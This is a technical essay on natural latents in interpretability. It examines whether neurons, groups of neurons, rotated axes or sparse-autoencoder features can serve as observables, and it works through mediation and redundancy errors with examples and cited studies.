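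The parity rule is artificial, but information that exists only in combinations of parts is common. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) points out that one cannot tell from any single atom in a dog that it is part of a dog, since the same atom in the same state could belong to a cat or an elephant. According to the reply, strong redundancy is indeed too strict for most everyday concepts, but weak redundancy is too loose, because one could remove far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog.

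The reply suggests an intermediate condition, such as requiring most random subsets containing 2% of the atoms to reveal the latent. A simple version of this doesn't work either. Tricks similar to the parity rule can encode information so that any 2% of the variables reveal it while any smaller set reveals nothing, although they require each variable to have an enormous amount of entropy. The intermediate condition would still rule out the four-bit example, because only two of the six possible pairs of bits reveal whether bits 1 and 2 differ.

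### Why larger pieces give better bounds

Despite this risk, experimenters have a good reason to merge observables, because the error bound for weak redundancy grows with their number. This is why Wentworth and Lorell grouped the die's 1,000 rolls into two batches.

The growth comes from adding up many small errors. Suppose that Λ mediates exactly, and that another latent, Λ′, can be recovered to within ε_i bits after dropping X_i. Someone who already knows Λ then learns the observables one at a time. Given Λ and the earlier observables, X_i can provide new information about Λ′ only to the extent that all the other observables together leave Λ′ uncertain. That is at most ε_i bits, so

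H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + ... + ε_n

For the die, suppose that every probability of rolling an even number is equally likely beforehand. Let Λ be the die's bias, and let Λ′ record whether more than half of the 1,000 rolls were even. Any 999 rolls determine Λ′ unless exactly 500 of them were even, which happens one time in 1,000. Λ′ then depends on the missing roll, which leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty. Each ε_i is therefore only about 0.001 bits, but a thousand of them add up to about 1 bit. A yes-or-no latent can't have more entropy than that anyway, so the bound is useless.

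With two batches, each batch leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. This is about 40 times the error for a single dropped roll, but the bound adds only two such errors, giving about 0.08 bits. The true uncertainty about Λ′ given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is now within a factor of two of the true value.

Strong redundancy avoids this growth, since the proof needs only two of the observables. One of the two authors says in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math* that they have mostly shifted to looking for strong redundancy. But single rolls fail the strong test, just as single coin flips did, so the experimenter needs larger pieces either way.

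Grouping variables into larger observables can also determine whether a natural latent exists. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that three flips of a biased coin have none. Any candidate would have to be readable from the first flip, so it would be practically equivalent to that flip, but the other two flips don't reveal the first. Using large batches of flips as the observables solves the problem. The post applies the same approach to dogs. Because one dog may have three legs, the observables should be random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs.

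Some plausible latents fail even after merging. One is the exact number of even rolls, which seems a reasonable stand-in for the bias but is the kind of summary Wentworth and Lorell warn against. Anyone who knows this total and 999 of the rolls can work out whether the last one was even. The problem persists with two batches, because the total and one batch's count give the other's count. By a rough calculation, the batches still share about 4.6 bits once the total is known. An overly precise latent therefore fails mediation, and an experimenter could mistake this for a poor choice of observables.

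For the die, it doesn't matter which rolls go into which batch. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar argument about the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to point the same way as their neighbours. Single magnets don't work as observables because neighbours affect each other directly. But when the magnets are strongly coupled, any large enough chunk reveals which way most of the grid points, and many ways of choosing well-separated chunks lead to approximately the same latent. This agreement is much better evidence than a low error on one grouping, since the four bits have a low error on every pairing even though the latents from different pairings don't agree at all.

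### Does locality settle the choice?

In his reply to the critics, Wentworth answered the two-particle objection by arguing that the world's local and causal structure gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. He expected this to be plenty for abstractions to converge. He saw no sense in variables that mix the states of five patches of spacetime that aren't close together. An agent's senses, for one thing, generally won't deliver the patches mixed in that way. We can still choose how to describe each patch, but that is the harmless kind of rewriting.

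A comment on *Natural Latents: The Math* takes the same view, treating each observable as a little "voxel" of spacetime. An agent is partly forced into this division because its sensors and actuators are in particular places. The commenter accepts that the voxels could be coarser or finer but expects locality to determine most of what matters.

Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it very reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and this change of variables isn't local. He also doubted that one could clearly separate local from non-local changes, because many overlapping local changes can add up to a change that involves many variables.

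For example, suppose we have a row of particles and add the first position to the second, then the new second value to the third, and so on along the row. Each step involves only two neighbours and can be undone, but the last variable ends up as the sum of all the positions. If the particles have equal masses, this sum is the centre of mass multiplied by the number of particles.

The definition that locality is supposed to fix also doesn't include locality. As Chan, Lang and Jenner explain, the Telephone Theorem needed some notion of "far away", whereas the later definition based on redundant information needs only a joint probability distribution over some variables. The distribution of the two particles doesn't show which description is local, because that depends on how the system changes over time.

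Even then, the answer may not be the positions. If two isolated particles exert a force on each other that depends only on their separation, each particle's position affects the other's motion, but the centre of mass and the separation change independently. If we chose the variables that interact least, we would therefore use the centre of mass and the separation, and the natural latent would disappear.

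In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) studied a precise version of this question for quantum systems. A system's Hamiltonian, a mathematical object, determines its possible energies and how it changes over time. They asked whether the list of energies alone is enough to recover a division of the system into parts that interact only in small groups. A random Hamiltonian usually allows no such division, but they argue that when one exists, it is almost always unique. Their proof assumes that at least one Hamiltonian of the relevant kind has a unique local division, and they found such an example numerically for a small system.

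They also describe an exception, the quantum version of a one-dimensional Ising chain, which is local in two different sets of variables. Some variables in the second set combine two neighbours from the first, and others combine a whole run of them, much like the running sum along the row of particles.

Physicists still disagree about whether a unique division into subsystems can emerge. *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) also derives a division from the energies, while *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026) argues that there are basic obstacles to a unique one. On balance, this work gives Wentworth's reply some support, but only for systems that already have a local description, which a trained network may not have.

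### Is anything local inside a network?

Networks have some built-in geometry. Layers and token positions come in a fixed order, and in many image networks the early units respond only to small patches of the image. But within a standard fully connected layer, every unit can receive input from every unit in the previous layer, so no two units are closer together than any other two.

The nearest counterpart to locality would be a set of variables that interact sparsely, so that each depends on only a few in the previous layer. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find such variables by changing the axes in each layer. Their method first finds the directions in which the activations vary most (the principal components) and rescales them to have equal variance. It then measures how strongly each direction affects the next layer and rotates the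 axes again to try to make the connections between layers as sparse as possible.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows that in a network with no nonlinear steps, each new variable the method produces connects to just one variable in the next layer. The method works less well in real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues found sparser interactions in a small image classifier and isolated the relevant features in a network trained on modular (clock-style) addition. But in two small language models, the interactions remained relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret than plain principal components.

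Sparse interaction may also be the wrong thing to look for if the aim is to find natural latents. In the two-particle example, the principal components are the sum and the difference of the positions, and S stops being redundant on those axes. More generally, the steps Bushnaq and colleagues use leave the variables within a layer uncorrelated over the dataset. Some natural latents could survive, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other in other ways. But the method removes all linear dependence among the variables, which is likely to be much of what a natural latent within the layer would summarise.

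Another approach has worked better with language models. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input and one on the output of the same block of neurons. They trained them to reconstruct accurately from a few active features, as usual, but also penalised the strength of the connections between input and output features. This left far fewer strong connections than with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and the features were about as interpretable.

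They then ran the method on language models whose weights had been reset at random. It achieved much less sparsity than on the trained models, so the sparse structure seems to be learned and not only imposed by the penalty. This is the best evidence here for a kind of locality inside ordinary language models. But it covers one block at a time, and the experimenter still chooses how heavily to penalise connections, which may affect the resulting features.

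Researchers can also build locality in from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The parts needed for a simple task were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training loss. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary dense models. A sparse model has something like the distinction between near and far in a gas, so Wentworth's reply might work for it. In the dense models most people use, an experimenter has to choose the axes first, and the simplest choice is the axes the network already has, its individual neurons.

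## Can individual neurons serve as observables?

Neurons are convenient observables because the network's design specifies them, so an experimenter doesn't have to train a second model or choose any axes. Two people studying the same network also start from the same list of neurons, which gives them the shared observables that the translation theorem requires.

In part of the network, the list isn't arbitrary either. Most of a transformer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Each block reads from the residual stream through one weight matrix, applies the neurons' nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and writes back to the stream through another matrix.

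The activation function acts on one number at a time, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated network computes something different from the original.

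We can reorder the neurons without changing the network's function. With ReLU, we can also double a neuron's activation if we halve its outgoing weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a comparison of separately trained transformers, finds that their MLP neurons differ in both order and scale. Neither difference affects the mediation or redundancy errors.

### The axes of the residual stream

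This argument doesn't apply to the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so we could rotate the stream, absorb the rotation into those matrices and get a network with the same outputs but different coordinates. (Some normalisation steps depend slightly on the axes, but they are easy to replace.) In theory, then, the stream has no privileged basis, that is, no set of axes that differs systematically from randomly chosen ones.

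Real models do have a privileged basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 axes. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the axes sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers in a list are far larger than the rest and equals 3 for normally distributed numbers. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

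They ruled out the normalisation steps and rounding errors as causes. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these models learned just as well. Of the remaining possible causes, they most suspected Adam, the algorithm most developers use to adjust weights during training. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

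*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested this on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, an older method that has no preferred axes, though training took about 16 times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent in small GPT-2 models.

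Adam may not be the only cause in larger models. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that changing the optimiser alone was not enough. They also had to use a single scale factor for all axes in the normalisation steps and add a learned projection next to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with about 1,819 for a standard one.

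The extreme axes may still do something useful. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so one huge value shrinks all the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use the extreme values for this kind of rescaling. In models with a learnable scaling step before normalisation, no single axis had persistently high values.

None of this makes the stream's axes good observables, because high kurtosis shows that the axes are unusual but not that they are informative. Kaul and colleagues found that the same axes were extreme whatever the input, and they suspect that these axes don't correspond to any meaningful feature. An axis that has the value 50 on every input has zero entropy, so it can't reveal any concept.

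There is also direct evidence that the axes could have been different. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Two of them represented their intermediate concepts in directions about 90 degrees apart, as expected of unrelated directions. Oskin then trained models to organise their intermediate layers around a randomly drawn basis, and they did so with no loss of quality on downstream tests. A redundancy error measured on single axes of the stream therefore depends partly on coordinates that do not affect how well the network works.

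### One concept in 1,000 neurons

Even where the axes are meaningful, one neuron may be too small a piece. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and a concept C is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each neuron's activation is

X_i = 0.1C + N_i

where the noise terms N_i are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The neurons are independent given C, so mediation is exact.

Someone who guesses C from the sign of one neuron's activation is wrong 46% of the time. If they add up the activations of 500 neurons, the contribution from C grows to 50, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only to √500, or about 22. A guess from the sign of the sum is wrong about 1.3% of the time.

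Now rotate the axes so that the first one weights all the neurons equally:

(X_1 + ... + X_1000)/√1000 = 3.16C + noise with a variance of 1

A guess from this axis is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The other 999 axes are at right angles to it, so C cancels out of them and guesses from them are no better than chance. The noise on the new axes is still independent, so mediation remains exact. The table gives the errors of C in bits.

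| Observables | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 single neurons | 0 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Two groups of 500 neurons | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 rotated axes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two groups of 500 rotated axes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under strong redundancy, single neurons clearly fail the test, while groups of neurons pass fairly well for the same layer and concept. Merging observables can never raise the strong redundancy error, and here it lowers the error enough to change the result.

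After the rotation, nothing passes. Weak redundancy fails because dropping the first axis loses all the information about the concept, and grouping axes doesn't help because only one group can contain the first axis. This is awkward because interpretability researchers usually hope to find an axis that lines up with a concept. Such an axis makes the concept easy to read but removes the redundancy a natural latent needs.

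Most rotations do much less damage than this one. If we choose the new axes at random, each will typically carry a signal about as large as a single neuron did, and we can still recover C from a random half of them with an error of about 1.3%. In the residual stream, large groups of axes are therefore easier to defend as observables than single axes, as long as the concept's direction has no special relation to the axes.

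### Random subsets of real layers

Real layers can look a lot like this example. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied 30 image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a linear probe to do a new classification task from the activations of randomly picked neurons in the last layer before the output, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer. They repeated each measurement with five random picks of neurons.

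In one layer of a ResNet50, a standard image network, a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. Reaching 90% of the full layer's accuracy took about 10% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 and for a dataset of pet breeds, about 50% for a task with 100 classes, and about 80% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Different random subsets of the same size gave very similar results, so the information wasn't concentrated in a few neurons.

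The width of the layer matters. When Nanda and colleagues narrowed the final layer of a ResNet50 to eight neurons, the probe needed more than 90% of them. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made almost no difference, which is surprising because one would expect it to force a network to spread its information out.

They also compared random neurons with random projections, in which each number is a random weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. In the 1,000-neuron example, the two would do about equally well. In the real layers, random neurons did much better, so the neuron axes seem to be special in some way there.

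These results support strong redundancy over large random groups of neurons. This is much stronger than weak redundancy, but the results don't show that any single neuron reveals the class. They resemble the intermediate condition suggested for dogs and their atoms, where most random subsets of a certain size must reveal the latent.

Accuracy is also a loose guide to errors in bits. Suppose the whole layer classifies 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and a subset of its neurons classifies 85% correctly. By Fano's inequality, a 15% error rate among ten equally common classes can leave as much as 1.1 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the class. As Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy, so a concept that applies only to those classes could be much less redundant than the average suggests.

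### Do the groups share anything else?

The diffused-redundancy experiments don't test mediation. Suppose the second half of a layer were an exact copy of the first. Either half would predict the class equally well, and if each half determined the class, the class would be perfectly redundant. But it would be a very poor mediator, because the halves would also share information about the lighting, the background and the animal's pose.

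Large subsets of neurons probably share much more than the class label. Nanda and colleagues measured how similarly two sets of neurons arrange the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images, two random picks of 10% of the neurons scored about 0.8. A probe on a large enough random subset also did about as well as one on the same number of principal components, so the subset captured most of the layer's variation.

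Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing mediation in an older study of image networks, *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They kept random chunks of neurons from the last hidden layer and deleted the rest without retraining. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 neurons in that layer, chunks of about 100 neurons or more still classified the training images almost perfectly. Beyond that size, the extra error on new images shrank in proportion to the inverse square root of the chunk's size, as it would if each neuron added an independent measurement.

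They then used a chunk to predict the whole layer's activations by linear regression. For large enough chunks, the prediction was almost perfect, and the errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. These results are roughly what mediation predicts if the chunk's contents are the latent. Since any large enough chunk works, the same contents are also roughly redundant over chunks.

This is encouraging for groups of neurons, but it doesn't measure the mediation error, because uncorrelated errors can still be dependent. Tiny correlations also add up over many neurons. If the errors of 512 neurons are normally distributed, with pairwise correlations of magnitude 0.01 and random sign, the errors share roughly 10 bits of information in total.

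Doimo and colleagues estimated that the layer's activations varied along about 12 dimensions for CIFAR-10, so the latent would be something like a 12-dimensional summary of the image rather than a single concept. The effect appeared only when the network fitted its training data perfectly and was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

### Neurons in language models

The evidence from language models seems more mixed. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) trains probes on MLP neurons to detect factual errors in a model's answers. It compares selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. On TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size. In another comparison, the selected neurons from a Qwen model did no better than random ones at any set size.

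*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some computations use very few neurons, and that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder features do. This strengthens the general case for studying neurons but is less helpful for redundancy, because a concept that only a few neurons carry can't be read from most of them.

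Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. After "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model favour words that start with a vowel. Those six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons in total. On most prompts ending in "an", keeping only these six neurons, plus four others that are nearly always important, largely preserved the model's prediction.

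Shilov and colleagues then removed neurons from the group and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence. With all six neurons, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. They call this "redundant voting". But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

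The first group looks weakly redundant, and the second is not even that. These are only analogies, because deleting a neuron shows whether the model uses it, whereas H(Λ|X_i) depends on what the neuron reveals about Λ. Many other neurons probably reveal that the last word was "an" without affecting the next word. The groups also explain only part of the model's behaviour. For 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

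Single neurons therefore tend to fail strong redundancy whether a concept is spread out or concentrated. If it is spread across many neurons, each one carries too little information about it, though large random groups can pass. If it is concentrated in a few neurons, most of the others carry no information about it, and the result for large random groups may depend on which group happens to contain those few.

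### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that respond to both "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons automatically, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

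The share of readable neurons depends partly on the network's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarizes research in which a different activation function raised the share of neurons a person could quickly understand from 35% to 60%. The change may also have made other features harder to find.

The effect of polysemanticity on the two conditions depends on whether the neurons share their extra meanings. Suppose that poetry and dice each appear in 10% of images, independently, and that two neurons both fire whenever either one is present. If the latent is "poetry", the redundancy error is 0.19 bits, out of a possible 0.47, because a neuron that fires could be responding to dice alone. The mediation error is 0.42 bits, because the neurons also share information about dice. The latent "poetry or dice" has no error, so it would pass the test even though nobody uses that concept,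 and the low error would give the experimenter no sign of the problem.

If the second neuron instead responds to poetry or cheese, with cheese just as common and independent of the others, "poetry" is an exact mediator because it is all the two neurons have in common. The redundancy error is still 0.19 bits. Extra meanings therefore weaken redundancy even when they are unrelated, but they weaken mediation only when the neurons share them.

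Superposition is a possible explanation for polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by assigning each feature a direction instead of a neuron. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere slightly with one another. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer could have fewer features than neurons, with the feature directions at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons' axes.

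Even in that simpler case, a single concept can fail to mediate between the two halves of the layer. Suppose the 1,000 neurons carry 20 independent concepts like C, each with its own pattern of plus and minus signs across the neurons, with the patterns at right angles within each half. Either half reveals any one concept to within 0.05 bits. But given that concept, the two halves still share about 0.9 bits through each of the other 19, for a total mediation error of about 17 bits. The list of all 20 concepts mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is about 1 bit out of 20. The natural latent is therefore the whole list rather than any single concept on it.

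With superposition, the same 1,000 neurons might hold 2,000 concepts, most of which are inactive (set to zero) at any moment. If the sign patterns are random, each active concept adds about 0.01 to the variance of the noise when reading another. Twenty active concepts add about 0.2, which is modest compared with the original variance of 1. All 2,000 would add about 20 and make the concepts very hard to read, so this works only if few of them are active at once.

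Superposition makes every concept somewhat less redundant, because interference makes it harder to read from any group of neurons. It also makes a single concept very unlikely to mediate between two large groups, since they share so many others. A latent that includes all the shared concepts could pass, but it would be little more than a description of everything in the layer. The usual response is to replace the neurons with a larger dictionary of features, each meant to carry one concept. In the 1,000-neuron example, though, giving the concept its own axis removed the redundancy.

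## Do sparse-autoencoder features make better observables?

The 1,000-neuron example makes sparse-autoencoder features look unpromising as observables, since a sparse autoencoder is designed to find a separate axis for every concept in a layer. Many interpretability researchers would still try these features first, because they are often easier to understand than neurons.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made the case for features by studying a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, and argued that the typical feature was interpretable. They took no position on whether a network is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

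### How an SAE learns its features

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector x, subtracts a fixed vector b and computes one number for each feature i, replacing negative results with zero:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x. Each feature has a direction d_i of length 1, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the feature activations:

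x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ...

Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and pushes most features to zero on any given input. The experimenter picks λ, and a higher value gives sparser features but worse reconstructions. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

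This loss has no term for meaning or independence. The hope is that if a layer's activations are sums of a few concept directions, the sparsest accurate description will use those directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They assume that the data come from sparse underlying variables and that the network needs all of them for its task. Under these and some further conditions, the activations are a linear function of the variables, and ideal sparse coding recovers the variables but not their order. The order of the observables doesn't affect mediation or redundancy, so any two experimenters would end up with the same observables.

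### What sparsity does to the two conditions

Suppose a concept appears in the activations with strength a along some direction. One feature that points that way adds an L1 penalty of λa. Two features that point the same way, each with half the activation, add the same total, so the L1 penalty doesn't rule out exact copies. But the copy takes up a place in the dictionary that could have gone to another concept. If the two features instead point 30 degrees to either side of the concept's direction, the penalty rises by 15%. In a TopK SAE, every copy counts toward the k features that can be active at once.

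SAE training therefore does little to encourage storing a concept twice, but strong redundancy over single features would require the concept to be recoverable from each feature in the dictionary alone. Using two random halves of the dictionary as the observables helps only if the half without the concept's own feature contains enough related features.

The error in bits can hide this failure, because most features are rarely active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The features that reappeared in nearly every run were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens. The on/off state of a feature with that rate has an entropy of only 0.04 bits, so its redundancy error can't exceed 0.04 bits even if the observables are independent of it. An experimenter who accepted errors below 0.05 bits would always pass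 such a feature. Dividing the error by the latent's entropy avoids this problem.

SAE features create a different problem for mediation. Suppose the concepts in a layer are independent and the SAE finds all of them perfectly. The features are then independent too, so a constant mediates between them, and no latent with much entropy can be redundant. In this ideal case, a better SAE leaves less for a natural latent over the features to summarise. Real concepts depend on one another (snow and cold weather often occur together), so real features will share some information, but the experimenter can't assume that all of it comes from the network.

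For example, the main SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' study had 16,384 features and kept 64 active at a time. If every set of 64 were equally likely, the features would still share about 4.3 bits of information in total, because the TopK rule fixes the number of active features. That is small next to the roughly 600 bits needed to specify which 64 are active, but a mediation test would detect it.

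### Larger dictionaries split concepts

The experimenter also chooses the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They tested whether a larger dictionary contains new features or just finer versions of the old ones by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measuring the effect on reconstruction.

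Leask and colleagues found both new features and features that overlapped with old ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE did considerably worse on text where that feature was active. Adding an overlapping feature without removing its counterpart made the reconstruction worse.

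Features can split as a dictionary grows. For example, several features for particular kinds of mathematics can replace a single feature for mathematical text. Features can also combine. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with three colour features and three shape features, and a larger one with nine features for the combinations, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser because only one feature is active for each object instead of two.

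To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. It explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means many features don't break down this neatly. Still, a language model shown descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

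Splitting can make a real concept do worse than no concept. Suppose 10% of passages are mathematical, and each belongs to exactly one of ten equally common branches. A small dictionary has one feature for mathematics, while a large one has a feature for each branch. The table gives the errors in bits when the observables are the ten branch features.

| Latent | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
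| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the passage is mathematical | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Which branch it belongs to, if any | 0 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

"Mathematical" has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a single branch feature leaves nearly all of that uncertainty in place. More surprisingly, the concept is about 20 times worse than a constant as a mediator. The ten features are almost independent when we don't condition on the concept, because each is so rare. But once we know that a passage is mathematical, ruling out algebra makes geometry more likely. An experimenter who used this dictionary would conclude that mathematics is not a natural latent, but would learn very little about the network from that result.

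Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible for steering a model or finding a bug, but if an experimenter tunes the dictionary until a favoured latent passes a test of natural abstraction, the pass is not evidence that the latent is a natural abstraction.

### Different seeds give different features

Even with the size fixed, two experimenters may not get the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The SAEs received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They then paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights.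 They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds didn't help much, since about 35% of the features in one Pythia SAE had no match in any of eight others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so an experimenter couldn't filter them out by reading their descriptions.

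*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that that work, on GPT-2, used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design, which they also found to be more stable than TopK. In their own tests, larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it.

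In Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to things like punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8%.

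This is more favorable to features than the 42% suggests, but both studies define a match loosely. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart. That is much closer than chance, since random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. But an angle of about this size hid the latent completely in the two-particle example, so two experimenters with "the same" feature may still measure different errors.

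The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to use the same observables, but SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different sets of features. Keeping only the features that recur across seeds would address this, though the discarded features carry some of the layer's information, and a latent that depends on rare details could be lost with them.

Another repair uses the subspace that the unstable features occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this subspace was much the same in every run, although individual unstable features rarely reappeared. They reproduced this with synthetic data in which 80 concepts each had their own direction and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A feature in the plane had about a one in four chance of reappearing, because each SAE divided the plane differently.

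If seeds disagree only about the axes within a subspace, the experimenter could treat the whole subspace as one observable, because rotating the axes inside an observable changes neither condition. This would work well for the synthetic plane but less well for GPT-2, where the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's and the stable ones about 80%. These add up to well over 100%, so the two subspaces must overlap and the experimenter can't simply make each one a separate observable.

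### Curved concepts and the shape of the SAE

Concepts with a natural order often share a plane. For example, language models arrange the months of the year roughly in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire studied how SAEs represent such curved structures, which they call manifolds. They describe two extremes, in which an SAE either captures a manifold with a few features that act as coordinates for all of it, or shatters it into many features that each respond to one small region.

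The choice of SAE can decide the result of a natural-latent test. Suppose all months are equally common, and an SAE splits the circle of months into 12 features, one for each month. The month has an entropy of 3.58 bits, and any one feature leaves 3.17 bits of it uncertain. Suppose another SAE instead represents the circle with two features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates. If January is at the far right, each coordinate leaves only 0.83 bits of uncertainty, because most of its values belong to two months.

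Rotating the two axes by 7 degrees gives every month its own value on each coordinate. Without noise, the error then falls to zero, and the month becomes an exact natural latent over the two features. With realistic noise, the error would be somewhere between zero and its value before the rotation, because some of the months' values are close together. The same circle can therefore pass perfectly or fail almost completely, depending on how the axes are oriented.

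In tests on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that an SAE captured the manifolds most compactly when it could use about four features at once. With fewer, it shattered the manifolds, and with more, it used many partly redundant features, which they call dilution.

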